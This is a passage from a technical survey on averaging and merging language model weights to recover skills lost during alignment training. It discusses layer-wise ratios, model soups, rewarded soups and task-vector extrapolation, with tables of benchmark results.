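Another explanation is that training may stop near the edge of a flat minimum, a wide region of weights with nearly the same low loss. The average of two such endpoints can be closer to the centre. For example, if the loss is (θ − 3)², endpoints at 2 and 4 both have a loss of 1, while their average, 3, has a loss of 0.

Neyshabur and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture, and some averages of their fine-tuned networks did slightly better than both of the networks being averaged. The explanation makes most sense for runs on the same data, which might stop on opposite sides of a minimum. A base model has not trained on the alignment data, so there is less reason to expect it to be on the opposite side of a minimum from the aligned model.

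Averaging seems to do more than undo the last part of alignment training. Undoing that part could help by itself, because alignment might overshoot on a particular skill. In the RLHF experiment, common sense scores rose and then fell, so an earlier checkpoint might be better than the final one. But the averaged model seems to have scored slightly higher than any checkpoint from that run.

Hu and colleagues offer a similar geometric interpretation for calibration, based on linear mode connectivity. They also found that performance collapsed when they set α above 1, which extends the line beyond the instruction-tuned model. This collapse is consistent with a low-loss region that has an edge, whereas a network that stayed linear well past its endpoints would probably get worse gradually.

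They suggest Bayesian model averaging as another possible basis for a theory. It combines the predictions of many models, weighting each by how plausible it is given the data D:

p(y|x) = Σ_i P(θ_i|D) p(y|x, θ_i)

When plausible models disagree, their combined prediction is less confident. If one model gives an answer 95 percent and an equally plausible one gives it 25 percent, the combined prediction is 60 percent. An averaged network can be seen as an approximation of this combined prediction that takes less compute. But interpolation averages weights instead of probabilities, uses only two models, and chooses α based on test results rather than each model's plausibility.

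There is also evidence against the idea that weight averaging works as a Bayesian mixture, which should improve calibration. Wortsman and colleagues tested 20 image models that differed only in their random seeds. Averaging the models' outputs improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not have the same effect.

The near-linear argument explains calibration more simply. Suppose the instruction-tuned model scores its preferred option 4 points above the only alternative, which gives a confidence of 98 percent. If the base model's gap is 0.5, its confidence is 62 percent. At α = 0.4, the averaged gap is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9, and the confidence is 87 percent. Averaging restores calibration here because the base model was well calibrated. The image models that differed only by seed had no well-calibrated endpoint.

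This would account for the steady fall in Gemma-3-12B's calibration error as the base model's share grew. It wouldn't by itself explain why accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked at a mix of the two models. That would require the models to make different mistakes, some of which averaging corrects. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they have no formal theory of why averages beat both endpoints. A direct test would be to count the questions that both models get wrong but the averaged model gets right, as Lin, Tan and colleagues did for images.

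## Different averaging ratios for different layers

Averaging with a single ratio moves every layer of an aligned model back towards its earlier weights by the same proportion. Lin and colleagues found that the benefit depends a lot on which layers move, and developed a method that gives each block of layers its own ratio.

### Averaging one part at a time

They divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). Each test averaged the SFT and aligned weights in one part and left the other two parts fully aligned. For the input part, the resulting network is

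- layers 1 to 8: (1 − α)θ_SFT + αθ_aligned
- layers 9 to 26: θ_aligned

The three parts gave clearly different trade-offs. Averaging the input part raised both the reward and the language scores, whereas averaging the whole network recovers skills but lowers the reward somewhat. The pattern also appeared after DPO and PPO, and Zephyr-7B showed similar trends when PairRM, a public preference model, scored its answers.

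If alignment needs little from the first layers, restoring some of their SFT weights should lower reward only slightly, but it is surprising that reward rises. Lin and colleagues see the rise as support for their feature-diversity theory. A simpler possibility is that some of the change in those layers was overshoot that helped neither reward nor the capabilities being recovered, and averaging reduced it.

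They then tried unequal ratios chosen by hand. Starting from a base ratio of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, they used it everywhere, lowered it by 0.1 in the output part, or lowered it by 0.1 in both the middle and output parts. Some unequal combinations beat the single-ratio curve across several benchmarks. These patterns are also a further clue to what α means in these results. If α is the SFT model's share, as the plots suggest, the unequal patterns move the input layers furthest back toward the SFT model, which is the natural thing to try after the tests on separate parts. Under the printed formula, they would move the input layers back the least.

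### Heterogeneous model averaging

Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) searches for the ratios automatically. It divides the layers into K blocks, three by default, and block k of the averaged model is

θ^[k] = (1 − α_k)θ_SFT^[k] + α_kθ_aligned^[k]

The user chooses an overall α, and the method searches for the ratios α₁, …, α_K that average to α and give the highest reward. Without the fixed mean, the search could keep the weights close to the aligned model's, which would leave the forgetting in place.

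Maximising the reward directly would take another round of reinforcement learning, so Lin and colleagues use the aligned model's best answers as a substitute:

1. Train the aligned model in the usual way.
2. Generate answers with it to prompts from the preference-training data, and sample about 2,000 from the 5,000 answers with the highest reward.
3. Adjust the K ratios, and nothing else, to make those answers as probable as possible under the averaged model.
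4. Average the two models with the resulting ratios.

If D is the set of sampled prompts x and answers a, step 3 solves

maximise Σ_(x,a)∈D log π(a|x; α₁, …, α_K), subject to (α₁ + … + α_K)/K = α

where π is the probability under the averaged model.

The search needs no examples of the skills at risk, which helps because nobody can list every skill a model might lose. But it also doesn't measure whether the averaged model keeps those skills. The objective favours imitating the aligned model, and only the fixed mean of the ratios limits how closely the result can match it. This works well if moving back towards the SFT model protects old skills about equally in every block, and the tests on separate parts of the model give some reason to doubt that.

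### The missing factor of K

To keep the mean fixed, the method turns K unrestricted numbers s₁, …, s_K into ratios:

r_i = σ(s_i) + ε

α_i = α × r_i / (r₁ + … + r_K)

Here σ is the logistic function, and a larger ε keeps the ratios closer together. As printed, the formula makes the ratios add up to α, when their mean should be α. Suppose K = 3, α = 0.4 and ε = 0, and the three values of σ(s_i) are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The formula then gives ratios of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, whose mean is about 0.13. Multiplying them by K gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.4 as intended.

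The printed formula therefore seems to be missing a factor of K. This may be more than a typesetting error, because the paper's example follows the same formula. For K = 3 and ε = 1, the example gives a range of 0.2α to 0.5α for each ratio, while the corrected range would be 0.6α to 1.5α. The corrected formula would also need to cap the ratios at 1, since 1.5α exceeds 1 when α is above two-thirds.

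If the experiments used the printed formula, an HMA model labelled α = 0.2 had a mean ratio of about 0.07, so comparing it with a single-ratio model at 0.2 would be misleading. Comparing whole trade-off curves would still be fair, because the curves plot reward against skill and α only labels the points.

### How large the gains are

On OpenLLaMA-3B, HMA improved on the curve for a single averaging ratio with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Lin and colleagues also tested it, with their α set to 0.2, on two larger models trained with DPO. They measured win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against GPT-4's own.

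| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, but the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the rise of 1.22 points for Zephyr-7B-β equals about ten prompts, and the rise of 0.2 points for the Gemma version equals fewer than two. At win rates this low, sampling error is around 1 point, so the larger rise could be chance and the smaller one is no evidence of better alignment. The reading gain for Zephyr-7B-β is more substantial, at roughly a third of the distance to the SFT end of the curve.

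The table also compares HMA with no averaging. It shows that averaging can recover some skill without lowering the win rate, but it does not show that separate ratios work better than a single one. The evidence for that comes from the plotted curves, where learned preference models score the answers.

### Why more blocks did slightly worse

HMA had a slightly worse trade-off curve with six or nine blocks than with three, but still a better one than averaging with a single ratio. At the same nominal α, more blocks meant a higher reward and lower reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With more ratios to adjust, the search can fit the high-reward answers more closely, which weakens skills that the objective leaves out.

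The reward went up, which distinguishes this from the usual overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same type. The extra ratios probably let the search move back toward the pre-alignment weights mainly in blocks that matter little for alignment, and those may not be the blocks that need restoring to recover the old skills.

The missing factor of K could produce part of this pattern. If α is the SFT model's share and the experiments used the formula as printed, going from three blocks to nine would cut the average SFT share from α/3 to α/9. The model would be closer to the aligned endpoint, with higher reward and weaker reading skill. That would explain the movement along the curve, but not why the curve got slightly worse.

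### Learning the ratios from task data

An earlier way to set separate ratios came from image classification. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, combined eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different task, into one. Layer l of the merged model is

θ^l = θ_pre^l + Σ_k λ_k^l (θ_k^l − θ_pre^l)

where θ_pre is the pretrained model, θ_k is the model for task k, and λ_k^l is the share of that task's update to keep in that layer. The method adjusts these shares to lower the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test images, which makes the predictions more decisive. Entropy can stand in for the unknown loss because the two were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

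A single coefficient for all tasks and layers gave an average accuracy of 69.1 percent. Using one coefficient per task raised it only to 71.1 percent, while using separate coefficients for each layer raised it to 80.1 percent. The early layers generally got smaller coefficients, so they stayed closer to the pretrained model.

Entropy is a doubtful guide for aligned language models, though. Instruction tuning already makes them overconfident, and minimizing entropy would penalize a better-calibrated average.

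Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using AdaMerging with labelled reading comprehension data to learn a ratio for each of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers. The resulting models did poorly on common sense questions, which were absent from the data. This supports the worry that ratios fitted to one skill may not preserve others. However, common sense scores changed by only about a point in the original experiment, so translation would have been a stronger test.

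Yang and colleagues' own results were mixed when they merged models for six tasks and tested the merged model on two others. Compared with a single coefficient, AdaMerging raised accuracy on house numbers from 44.9 to 60.9 percent but lowered it on aerial scenes from 52.3 to 50.2 percent, both below the pretrained model's 60.7 percent. One of the six merged tasks was recognizing handwritten digits, which probably helped with house numbers.

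### A ratio that rises with depth

Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, replaced the learned ratios with a straight line. In a network with L layers, layer ℓ keeps this share of its fine-tuning update:

α_ℓ = γ + (1 − γ)(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

With γ = 0.2, the first layer keeps 20 percent of its update, a layer halfway up keeps 60 percent, and the last keeps all of it. The user chooses only γ, and no gradient training is necessary.

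They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on each of eight image tasks in turn and tested it on that task and on the other seven.

| Model | Fine-tuned task (%) | Other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |

LiNeS recovered almost everything the model had lost and scored only 0.2 points lower on the new task. Shrinking the updates to the deep layers instead sharply lowered accuracy on the new task. The result fits the tests on OpenLLaMA's input part, but Wang and colleagues interpret it differently. They see the early updates as mostly unnecessary for the new task and harmful to general features, which would explain why undoing them barely hurts performance on the new task but not why it would raise the reward.

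Choosing γ requires data. Wang and colleagues picked the value with the best weighted balance between performance on the new task and on the others, so someone repairing an aligned model would need tests of the skills they want to protect.

Two LiNeS experiments compare the rising ratio with a uniform one. The first applied LiNeS to 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with the share of the update kept rising from 0.5 to 1 across the layers, and then interpolated each result with the pretrained weights. The average curve beat WiSE-FT's on all five shifted test sets. The second experiment averaged all 70 models equally. The best uniform scaling of the update gave 80.17 percent on ImageNet and LiNeS gave 80.47 percent, a much smaller difference than in the first experiment.

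They also tested LiNeS on an aligned language model, but did not measure lost skills. They combined two versions of Llama 2 7B, one trained with PPO to write summaries that people prefer and the other to write faithful ones. LiNeS improved the trade-off between the two rewards. However, it kept the first layer's update at full size and doubled the last layer's, so some of the gain may have come from enlarging the update overall.

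### Later methods and the data they need

Most of the later methods set layer ratios for other purposes. *Expert Merging* (2025) and *RECALL* (2025) combine models with different specialities. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Wu and Lee, 2025) tries to separate a task skill from general instruction following, so that merging several models does not add the same instruction-following changes repeatedly. *SafeMERGE* (2025) repairs safety lost in later fine-tuning, and *QA-Merging* (2026) combines a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly.

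| Method | Data or models needed beyond those being merged | What sets the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| HMA | Preference-training prompts and a reward model | Likelihood of the aligned model's best answers |
| AdaMerging | Unlabelled inputs from each task | Low entropy |
| LiNeS | Scores on new and old tasks | Depth, with one tuned number |
| *Expert Merging* | Unlabelled inputs from each speciality | Match to each specialist's internal states and output scores |
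| *RECALL* | Example inputs | Similarity of the models' internal representations |
| Wu and Lee | An instruction-following update for comparison | Each layer's resemblance to that update |
| *SafeMERGE* | A model trained on safe answers, and a threshold | Whether a layer's update departs from a safety direction |
| *QA-Merging* | Questions sorted by the kind of reasoning they need | Match to the better-suited model's internal states |

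Only HMA needs no data or tests related to the skills it should preserve. A method such as Expert Merging could treat the SFT model as the specialist in old skills, but it would then need inputs that exercise those skills. Performance on skills left out of those inputs can drop, as AdaMerging's did on aerial scenes. Wu and Lee's method would need reversing, because it weakens the layers most associated with instruction following.

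*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) is closer to the alignment problem. To restore language skills to robot-control models, it merges them with the vision-language models they came from, using a learned ratio for each layer. It reports that each merged layer is more similar to both source models than those models are to each other, and takes this as a sign that the learned ratios balance the two well. But any average with positive shares of both models lies between them and has this property, so a single ratio for all layers would produce it too.

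### Input layers in newer models

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 out of 1 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The attention weights also changed most in the top layers.

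Zhao and colleagues infer that forgetting happens mainly near the output, where new information overwrites old. This contradicts *LiNeS*, which places the damage in the early layers. Zhao and colleagues measured where a model changes most, but a small change in an early layer could still do more harm than a large change in a later one. The scaling tests in *LiNeS* measure harm more directly, but they used image models.

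The idea that alignment depends little on the early layers has better support. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) divided vision-language models into thirds, much as Lin and colleagues did. Freezing the first third during reinforcement learning had a fairly weak effect, while freezing either of the other thirds removed most of the gains. Copying the trained middle and late layers into the SFT model also transferred improvements in reasoning.

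Experiments on text models support the same conclusion. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied middle-layer activations from an aligned Llama 3.2 model into its base version, which then behaved more like the aligned one. However, the test covered only one model family and part of one dataset. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) analysed how reinforcement learning and a form of distillation change a model's weights, and concluded that the useful changes are probably deeper than the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

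These results suggest that returning the early layers of newer models to their SFT weights would reduce alignment only slightly, but it is less clear whether this would restore lost skills. If those layers hardly changed, as in OLMo2, there may be little to restore. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) also found that interpolating any single block barely raised the loss, regardless of the block's depth. A direct test would average only the first third of a newer model's layers and measure the reward alongside several lost skills. The evidence that the reward and lost skills can improve together still comes mainly from OpenLLaMA-3B and Zephyr-7B.

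## Averaging several aligned models

Developers rarely train a model only once. They try different settings, data and objectives, then usually keep one result and discard the rest. Averaging can put several of these models to use. If θ₁, …, θ_k all come from the same starting point, their average is

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_kθ_k, with λ₁ + … + λ_k = 1

where λ_i is the share of model i. An average like this can help in two ways. Runs with the same purpose differ partly by chance, and averaging cancels some of the chance differences. Runs with different purposes have different strengths, and averaging may combine them.

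### Uniform and greedy soups

Wortsman and colleagues call an average of separately fine-tuned models a model soup. A uniform soup gives every model an equal share, so a few bad models can spoil it. A greedy soup avoids this by choosing its ingredients:

1. Fine-tune one pretrained model many times with different settings.
2. Rank the results by accuracy on held-out data, and start the soup with the best one.
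3. Go down the list, adding each model to the equal average unless held-out accuracy falls.

By construction, the greedy soup does at least as well as the best single model on the held-out data.

The best of the 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP described earlier scored 80.38 percent on ImageNet, slightly more than their uniform soup. The greedy soup used only 5 of the models and reached 81.03 percent. Both soups beat the best single model by about 3 points or more on the five shifted test sets.

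In a larger test, the greedy recipe kept 14 of 58 copies of an image model called ViT-G. The soup reached 90.94 percent on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72 percent for the single model that ranked first on held-out data. Gains were smaller on text. Each of four classification tasks had 32 fine-tuned versions of BERT or T5, two older language models, and the greedy soup beat the best version by 0 to 0.8 points.

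Such soups can reduce damage from random variation between runs, but not damage from changes that all the runs share. Suppose run i changes the starting weights by d + ε_i, where d is common to all runs and ε_i is independent random variation with an average squared length of s². Averaging k runs leaves d unchanged and reduces the average squared length of the random part to s²/k, so averaging four runs reduces it to a quarter of s².

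If every run forgets French because none of them trained on French, that loss is probably part of d, and adding more runs won't restore it. Interpolating with the SFT model does shrink d. A soup of similar RLHF runs is therefore a way to get a steadier aligned model, but not much of a remedy for the alignment tax. (A later method, WARP, builds averages of several runs into RLHF itself.)

### One model per reward

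Averaging models with different objectives is more promising for trade-offs. Suppose one reward model scores how complete a summary is and another scores how factual it is. The usual way to balance them is to train on a mixed reward, (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, but every new value of μ needs another training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, mix the weights instead:

1. Train one copy of the same starting model on each reward.
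2. Average the copies in many different proportions, which needs no more training.
3. Score the averages on validation examples, and keep the one that best fits the user's priorities.

With two rewards, the second step traces a curve of models θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.

"Rewarded Soups" tested weight averaging on LLaMA-7B, an open language model that had already been instruction-tuned. The tasks were summarisation, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. For each task, the paper used PPO to train two specialist models on different rewards, then averaged their weights in varying proportions. The averaged models did better than a straight line between the two specialists' scores would predict, and the curve of their scores passed through or close to the result of training one model on an equal mix of the rewards.

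For two summarisation tasks, they also trained on several other mixtures to draw a full front for comparison. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Mixed training scored better on news articles (0.340 against 0.367), and averaging scored slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Averaging required only two training runs per task.

However, the two rewards did not always conflict much. For tasks other than summarisation, Rame and colleagues used reward models that all measure whether an answer is adequate and differ mainly in how they were built. Averaging may have helped on these tasks partly by evening out the reward models' individual errors.

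Their image experiments suggest that averaging is less effective when rewards conflict. Averaging beat mixed training when the rewards were two similar measures of beauty in generated images, but mixed training won in an image-captioning test where training on one outlier reward, METEOR, lowered the other scores. This is a concern for alignment, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict.

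The image captioning experiments also help to distinguish the benefit of combining skills from that of reducing variance. Averaging models trained on the same reward (an ordinary soup) could not reproduce the range of trade-offs that came from averaging models trained on different rewards (a rewarded soup). Rame and colleagues found that the two methods could be combined, and they suspect that reduced variance explains why a rewarded soup sometimes beats training on a mixture of rewards.

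### When the averaged front is optimal

Rame and colleagues prove that averaging can reach the best possible trade-offs in a simplified case. Suppose each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best weights:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

Here η_i is how sharply reward i falls. For a user who wants to maximise (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, the best weights lie exactly on the line between θ₁ and θ₂, at

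λ = μη₂ / [(1 − μ)η₁ + μη₂]

The best share λ equals the user's priority μ only if both rewards fall equally sharply or the user cares about just one of them. If the user values the two rewards equally and the second falls three times as sharply, λ should be 0.75.

In a real network, some weights matter more to one reward than to the other, so each weight j has its own η₁ʲ and η₂ʲ, and therefore its own best λ. A single λ is guaranteed to be optimal only if the ratio of η₂ʲ to η₁ʲ is the same for every weight, which is another reason to consider separate values of λ for different layers.

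The proof also limits how much a single ratio can lose. Let M be the largest factor by which η₁ʲ and η₂ʲ differ for any weight. If μ = 0.5 and each specialist scores Δ below the other on the other's reward, the loss is at most

(Δ/4) × [(M − 1)/(M + 1)]²

That is about 3 percent of Δ for M = 2 and 17 percent for M = 10.

These results assume that each training run reaches the maximum of its reward and that the rewards are quadratic. RLHF runs usually stop well short of the maximum, partly because of the KL penalty, so the theory is more useful for explaining when a single ratio might fail than for predicting the best ratio.

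### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

If the objectives come as datasets, one can also train a single model on the mixed data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared this with merging for three common alignment goals: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by the goal or pair of goals they served.

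For merging, they trained one model per group with DPO and combined the five models. For data mixing, they trained a single model on data from all the groups and tried three ways to choose the proportions or filter out conflicting examples. The table gives the average percentage change across the three goals, relative to the starting model.

| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best model from a single group | +9.68 | +0.39 |
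| Best data mixture | +10.16 | +1.53 |
| Plain weight average | +7.39 | +0.04 |
| Rewarded soup | +9.60 | −0.16 |
| TSVM | +13.00 | +2.45 |
| RESM | +14.97 | +3.36 |

TSVM and RESM break each layer's update into separate directions and reduce the overlap between models before combining them. RESM is the paper's own method.

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data, but simple averaging did not do especially well. On both Llama-3 and Mistral, the plain average and the rewarded soup scored below the best single-group model. The comparison between the rewarded soup and data mixing is less certain, because the printed average for the best Llama-3 mixture doesn't match its individual test scores. Recalculating from those scores gives about +8.8 instead of +10.16, which would put the mixture slightly below the rewarded soup. On Mistral, the data mixture still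 scored higher than both simple averages.

Most of the Llama-3 improvement comes from one part of the harmlessness score. That score averages SaladBench, which measures how often answers are safe, with OR-Bench, which measures how often a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 26.97 to 69.27 but lowered the SaladBench score from 91.16 to 89.92. The merged model had mainly become less prone to needless refusals, and its answers were slightly less safe. (One unsafe ingredient can also make a merge less safe.)

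A second experiment is closer to the problem of recovering lost skills. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3 with DPO in three successive stages, then merged the resulting models.

| Test | Before DPO | After three stages | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 78.09 | 76.12 | 79.82 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 58.99 | 54.57 | 58.47 |
| OR-Bench (harmless requests) | 26.97 | 71.61 | 62.66 |

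On these tests, the averaged model regained the lost mathematical ability and nearly all of the lost coding ability, but kept only about four-fifths of the improvement on OR-Bench. Its overall gain was lower than the final model's (+9.70 against +12.21) because the overall score weights OR-Bench so heavily. Someone who cared more about mathematics and code could reasonably prefer the averaged model. On HumanEval-Plus, another coding test, DPO had instead raised the score, and averaging removed most of the increase.

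### Searching over many checkpoints

A developer's leftover models seldom specialise in one goal each. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (Khalifa, Tan and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Cohere or its research arm, studied a more typical collection of 16 models with 104 billion parameters each. Half had finished SFT and half had finished preference training, with different data and settings. The SFT models were generally better at code, and the preference-trained models at following instructions.

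They searched for the best 16 shares with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that needs no gradients. It samples sets of shares, tests the merged models, and gradually shifts its sampling towards the sets that scored well. Each search tried 50 merges. The table shows a search for the highest mean score on code (MBPP) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Model | MBPP | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
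| Best single model on MBPP | 64.0 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| Best single model on IFEval | 56.8 | 72.0 | 64.4 |
| Best single model on the mean | 63.0 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| Equal average of all 16 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
| Searched average | 63.0 | 73.0 | 68.0 |

The average found by search scored nearly as high as the best model on coding and slightly higher than the best model on instruction following. When the search also included grade-school mathematics, the average had a mean score of 72.1, compared with 69.9 for the best single model.

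The evidence that searching beats an equal average is weaker. The search chose shares using the same tests that the table reports, so it could have benefited from chance variation in the scores. That variation may be large, since the equal average of all 16 models scores 70.1 on IFEval in one of the paper's comparisons and 68.2 in another, with the same recipe. On LBPP, a coding test that the search did not use, the searched average scored higher than the equal one in this experiment (32.3 against 29.8) but lower when the search targeted code and multistep reasoning (30.4 against 31.7).

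The equal average scored 23.6 on MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning, while the best of the 16 models scored 21.1. Because no single model scored that high, part of the benefit probably came from cancelling the models' different errors rather than from combining specialists. On MBPP, however, the equal average scored between the weakest and strongest models, as one would expect from a compromise.

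A model's own score poorly predicted its best share of the average. One model, trained only on code, scored zero on MUSR because it answered every question with code. It still had a share of 0.09 in the best average for code and reasoning, more than the 0.0625 it would get in an equal average. Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that seemingly bad models can be useful. This result may also mean that many sets of shares work about equally well, since 50 trials cannot explore 16 shares thoroughly.

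They estimate that a search takes at most 10 percent as much computation as one round of SFT and preference training. They based this on the number of examples, not their length, so the true figure depends on how long the test answers are compared with the training examples.

Public evidence on how averaging affects released models is harder to find. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 report mentions averaging models trained with different settings and data mixtures but gives no further details. Without a comparison between the averaged model and the models that went into it, nobody outside Meta can tell how much averaging helped. Lecorvé and colleagues did publish the mixing proportions for their Wolof models, but those models are much smaller and more specialised.

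### Models for a stated preference

Some newer methods produce a different merged model for each user's priorities. *Merge and Guide* (2025) trains each model in a rewarded soup on a different combination of rewards, rather than on a single reward, then calculates each model's share of the average from the user's priorities. This combines mixed training with weight averaging, as Rame and colleagues had suggested for conflicting rewards. A second stage adjusts the merged model's word choices during generation, using separate models that estimate future reward.

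*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) questions whether one set of shares can suit every prompt. A user may value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but a harmless request gives little reason to hold back on helpfulness. To measure the possible gain, the paper tries many sets of shares on each prompt and picks the one with the highest combined reward. This improved the combined reward by up to 13.1 percent on a safety dataset and 24.7 percent on summarisation, compared with setting the shares equal to the user's priorities. These are upper limits, since a real system would have to choose the shares before seeing the rewards. A better fixed set of shares might also achieve part of the gain, because the theory of rewarded soups predicts that the best shares can differ from the priorities.

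In *From Parameter to Representation*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct the merged model's final internal representation without changing the merged weights. They run the merged model and each specialist on the same unlabelled examples, then calculate the matrix that best maps the merged model's representations onto the specialists'. The user's priorities determine how much each specialist counts. The matrix has an exact formula, so recalculating it for new priorities is quick.

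On eight image-classification tasks, the correction raised one merged model's average accuracy from 81.1 to 85.4 percent. Separate specialist models averaged 90.5 percent. Wu and colleagues did not test the correction on alignment goals. An image classifier uses its final representation once, but a language model produces a new one for every token, so small errors in the correction could build up over a long answer.

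## Adding, scaling and pruning the alignment update

Averaging an earlier model with a later one amounts to starting from the earlier model and adding part of the change that training made. One can also add more than the full change, subtract it, delete some of its entries, or add it to a different model.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this change a task vector:

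τ = θ_after − θ_before

Adding it back at scale α gives

θ(α) = θ_before + ατ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after

Interpolation therefore means choosing α between 0 and 1. In the two-weight network introduced earlier, training moved the weights from (4, −2) to (1, −3), so τ is (−3, −1). Setting α to 1.5 gives (−0.5, −3.5), which is past the later model. Setting it to −0.5 gives (5.5, −1.5), which is in the opposite direction from the earlier model.

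### Addition, negation and analogy

Adding several task vectors to one pretrained model can give it several skills. A CLIP model with the vectors for two image tasks added kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. With all eight tasks, the best combination kept 91.2 percent.

Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model predicts text less well, went from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead left 1.8 percent of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. A random vector of the same size changed neither measure, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. But perplexity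 is a coarse check for side effects and would probably miss the loss of a particular skill.

Task vectors can also form analogies. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp data, the team combined three other vectors:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

The two "text" vectors came from training on unlabelled reviews. A medium-sized T5 model reached 93.0 percent this way, compared with 92.3 percent after training on Amazon labels alone and 93.4 percent after training on Yelp labels.

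Comparing two task vectors alone is a poor way to predict whether combining them will work. Hidekel and Raviv added 0.4 times one task's vector to a CLIP model fine-tuned on another task, for 30 combinations. The resulting loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.12 with the similarity of the two vectors, but 0.75 with a forecast based on how the receiving model's outputs respond to small changes in the direction of the added vector. These results cast doubt on Ilharco and colleagues' suggestion that vectors for different image tasks interfere so little because they are nearly at right angles to one another.

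### Scales above 1

If alignment training improves a model, moving the weights further in the same direction might improve it more. Hu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B, along the line from the base model's weights to those of the instruction-tuned version. Values are percentages.

| α | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 75.4 | 55.1 |
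| 1.2 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 |
| 1.8 | 17.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 0.6 |

The first increase in α past the instruction-tuned model lowers performance only slightly, but performance soon falls faster. At α = 2, the model is worse than the base model at following instructions and solving hard problems, and its MMLU-Pro score is close to guessing among ten options. Its calibration also gets worse.

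Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, report the opposite result for a different line, from an SFT model to the same model after preference training. Their method, ExPO, chooses a scale above 1 by scoring answers with a reward model. They tested it on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, using scales from 1.1 to 1.5. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations. AlpacaEval win rates, corrected for answer length, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points. For seven models the best scale was 1.5, the highest they tried, so a larger one might have scored better.

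They argue from a first-order approximation. If Ω(θ) measures how well a model is aligned, then for α slightly above 1

Ω(θ(α)) ≈ Ω(θ_after) + (α − 1) ∇Ω(θ_after)·τ

Extrapolation helps if alignment is still improving in the direction τ when training stops. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, because the KL penalty limits how far training moves the model and the reward signal is noisy.

Stopping training early should leave more room for extrapolation. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model was trained with DPO on different shares of one preference dataset, and each resulting model was extrapolated. The SFT model's length-corrected win rate was 8.7 percent.

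| Share of data | Win rate (%) | Best α | Win rate after ExPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 26 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 9 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 3.5 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 1.5 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 1.3 | 20.2 |

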